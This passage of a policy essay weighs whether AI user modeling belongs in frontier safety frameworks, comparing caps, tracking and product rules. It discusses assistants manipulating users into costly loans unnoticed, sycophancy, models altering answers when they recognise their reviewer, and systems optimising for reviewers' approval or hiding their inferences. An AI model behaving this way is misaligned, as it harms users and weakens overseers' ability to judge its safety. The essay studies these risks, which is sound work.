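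Manipulation could cause **severe** harm, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from one disastrous decision or from small losses to very many people. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assistant led 500 million people to lose $400 each per year through worse loans and purchases. The total would be $200 billion a year. If the assistant also raised their yearly risk of suicide by one in 100,000, 5,000 more people would die each year. No study has found harm on this scale.

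A fair test should also count only the damage that user modeling adds. If a persuader with no information about individuals could cause $190 billion of the $200 billion in damage, user modeling would account for the other $10 billion. The persuasion trials suggest that user modeling's share may be small, but they did not use long user histories or focus on people in distress.

The answer also depends on how a company adds up harm. The definition in the Preparedness Framework does not rule out counting many small losses together. OpenAI's other framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Those thresholds are much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but a year of slightly bad advice to millions of people might not count as a single incident.

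Harm that depends on holding a private conversation with each person and adapting to the replies probably meets the **net new** criterion, because companies could not do this cheaply before 2021. A ten-minute conversation with a salesperson who earns $18 an hour costs $3 in wages, so 100 million conversations would cost $300 million. An AI system could hold them for $2 million, assuming two cents per conversation. Harm from choosing advertisements with a stored profile mostly does not meet the criterion, because companies were inferring people's traits and targeting advertisements at them well before 2021.

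**Instantaneous or irremediable.** User modeling meets this criterion least well. Persuaded people can change their minds again, and in one study described earlier, most of the effect of talking with an AI had faded after five to ten months. The effect may not always fade, though. The conspiracy believers in Costello and colleagues' study were still less convinced two months later. A customer may be able to refinance a bad loan, and lawmakers have time to respond to a pattern of bad loans. But some harm is permanent, because people can't change a stolen record of their illnesses and family conflicts as they would a stolen password.

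The case for giving slow harm less priority also depends on somebody noticing it. In the experiment on hidden goals described earlier, most participants making financial decisions found the harmful adviser helpful. People who do not know an assistant has harmed them have no reason to complain, and they cannot easily compare experiences if each of them receives different advice. The sycophancy discussed in the essay on social media and accumulative AI risks is a similarly gradual problem.

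The European Code treats speed and irreversibility as factors that contribute to a severe risk but does not require them. This seems the better approach, because a slow harm is less urgent only if people can detect it in time to correct it.

User modeling probably does not qualify for tracking today under OpenAI's criteria. It fails or barely meets the last criterion, and the evidence on measurement and severity is incomplete. This does not justify ignoring it, because OpenAI created its research categories for capabilities in roughly this position.

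### Leaving it to product policy

An AI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously thought OpenAI's 2025 decision to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service was reasonable. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and more amorphous than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

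Product rules have advantages. They can be different for a lender's sales assistant and a tutor, and a company can change them within days when it discovers a new kind of abuse. A safety framework also becomes somewhat less effective if it covers every serious problem. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for including risks so that the most severe ones get attention in proportion to their size.

However, the companies that write these rules may also profit from weakening them. Google's change to its advertising policy shows how quickly a company can change a limit on its use of personal data. OpenAI's main published rule on manipulation concerns political views, so it would not help the woman with the overdraft. A safety framework at least requires a formal review. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision.

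Monitoring after release works better for some abuses than for others. An influence operation may leave traces such as linked accounts and repeated messages. When a bank's assistant frightens a customer into borrowing, the only trace is a conversation that looks ordinary, and the customer may be satisfied. Even if the developer is allowed to read the conversation, it may not know enough about the customer's finances to recognize the harm.

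### Governing influence and data

A second position is to regulate what companies store about people and how their systems influence them, but not what those systems infer. Its main attraction is that it targets the loan pitch in the banking example and still allows the cheaper plan. Controls on stored data also address theft of that data, which the frameworks' rules on model weights do not.

If a company with 30% of all users limits user modeling to stop its assistant from exploiting them, those users are safer even if its competitors do nothing. By contrast, restraint by a single developer may achieve little against biological weapons, because someone who wants to build one needs only one capable model without safeguards. Some of the benefit of limiting user modeling is lost if users leave for a more personalized competitor, and the limit does not stop a fraudster who downloads an open-weight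 model.

Limits on influence still depend on someone being able to recognize exploitation. The detectors described earlier still missed a good deal of it.

A fixed limit on data can also protect people less as models improve. If a model needs 100 messages to infer that someone is in debt, a company that keeps only the latest 30 offers some protection. If a later model needs only ten, the same limit offers almost none. Regulators who don't restrict inference itself would still have to measure it to know whether their other rules work.

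### Tracking without a cap

Developers could measure user modeling regularly without committing to restrict it. There are precedents. OpenAI promises to develop scenarios and tests for its research categories, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. In 2025, Anthropic monitored cyber capabilities without setting a threshold. It said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and further evidence might show that stricter ones were unnecessary.

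The same reasoning applies to user modeling. The best trials found that personalization added little, but they used older models and profiles with little detail. Tracking would show whether the effect grows as models improve and user histories become longer. Developers could also use the results to forecast when their models will reach the next tier of a risk, as the European Code requires.

Developers could track how well a model predicts the people who supervise it. Google DeepMind already has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which it defines partly as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's deployment setting. Those details arguably include the staff who test and approve the model. A test could measure whether a model changes its answers when it can identify its reviewer. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude's answers changed slightly with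 the user's identity.

Requiring developers to report a user-modeling score may change nothing if the score has no consequences, because a developer could report every increase and release the model anyway. Publishing the scores might even help sellers choose the model that profiles their customers best, and a company could advertise a high score as a sign of good service. Good tests would also need real people's histories, so testing would create another collection of sensitive data.

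Developers could partly address this objection by deciding beforehand which results would require a review. For example, a company could promise to reconsider its memory product if a profile added 5 points to persuasion or substantially increased the exploitation of people with money worries. The company would not have to claim that severe harm begins at these levels, only that results this large would show that the current evidence no longer applied.

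### Tracking with a cap

An older argument for limiting user modeling comes from research on making advanced AI safe. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant advised caution about systems that model people's preferences, approval or thinking. In their example, an AI system designs a public transport network for a new city, and people examine the design and like it. If the system did not model people, their approval is fairly independent evidence that the design is good. A system that did model them may have found a design that suits the way they judge rather than one that is good.

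A simple calculation shows why. Let a reviewer's approval, A, be the sum of a design's true quality, Q, and its appeal to that reviewer for other reasons, M. Measure each from its average, and suppose that Q and M are independent and follow normal distributions with variances σ_Q² and σ_M². The expected quality of a design that receives approval a is:

E[Q | A = a] = a × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_M²)

Suppose a reviewer's approval of a design is the sum of its quality, which has a standard deviation of 3, and its unrelated appeal to the reviewer, which has a standard deviation of 1. A design that scores 10 points above average for approval is then, on average, 9 points above average in quality. If a detailed model of the reviewer lets the system vary that appeal more, raising its standard deviation to 3, the same approval implies an average of only 5 points of extra quality, so the reviewer learns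 less about the design from liking it.

When an assistant models its user in depth, the user's satisfaction becomes weaker evidence that its advice was good. This concern is even stronger for a model whose developer relies on human reviewers to judge whether it is safe. A cap on user modeling would preserve some of the reviewers' independence. It would also be easier to introduce before people and businesses depend on assistants that store years of information about them.

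Kumar and Garrabrant wanted researchers to put more effort into systems that work without human models, but they did not propose limiting consumer assistants. They acknowledged that human models are hard to avoid. Many useful tasks require information about people, and a system can learn about people indirectly from data they produced. A system that plans transport might need only maps and passenger numbers, but an assistant that helps someone leave a job or understand a diagnosis has to model that person.

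Nobody knows where to set a general cap on user modeling. Developers can base a biological threshold on whether a model would enable a novice to create a known threat, but no comparable point marks where understanding a user becomes severely dangerous. A low cap would block ordinary help, while a high one might never apply. Developers might also meet a cap by training models to conceal what they infer, which would make the user modeling that remains harder to inspect.

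Competition is another obstacle. Anthropic no longer promises to follow all of its recommendations for the industry if other developers don't, because a developer that pauses while others continue may leave the least careful companies to set the pace of AI development. If Anthropic alone capped user modeling, it would lose customers who want a more personal assistant and have less influence over how other companies use the technology.

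A cap on particular combinations of user data and product goals is easier to defend than a cap on user modeling itself. A developer could bar an AI sales assistant from using a customer's long history if tests showed the history made the assistant more exploitative. The same model could still use that history to help the customer in a product without a sales goal. If later safeguards removed this effect in the tests, the developer could lift the restriction.

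Developers could limit user modeling more strictly in safety reviews. A developer can remove reviewers' names, email addresses and earlier conversations from the prompts it uses to test a model, and it can rotate reviewers so the model has less chance to learn what each one approves of. A capable model may still infer something from how a reviewer writes. These restrictions don't affect ordinary users.
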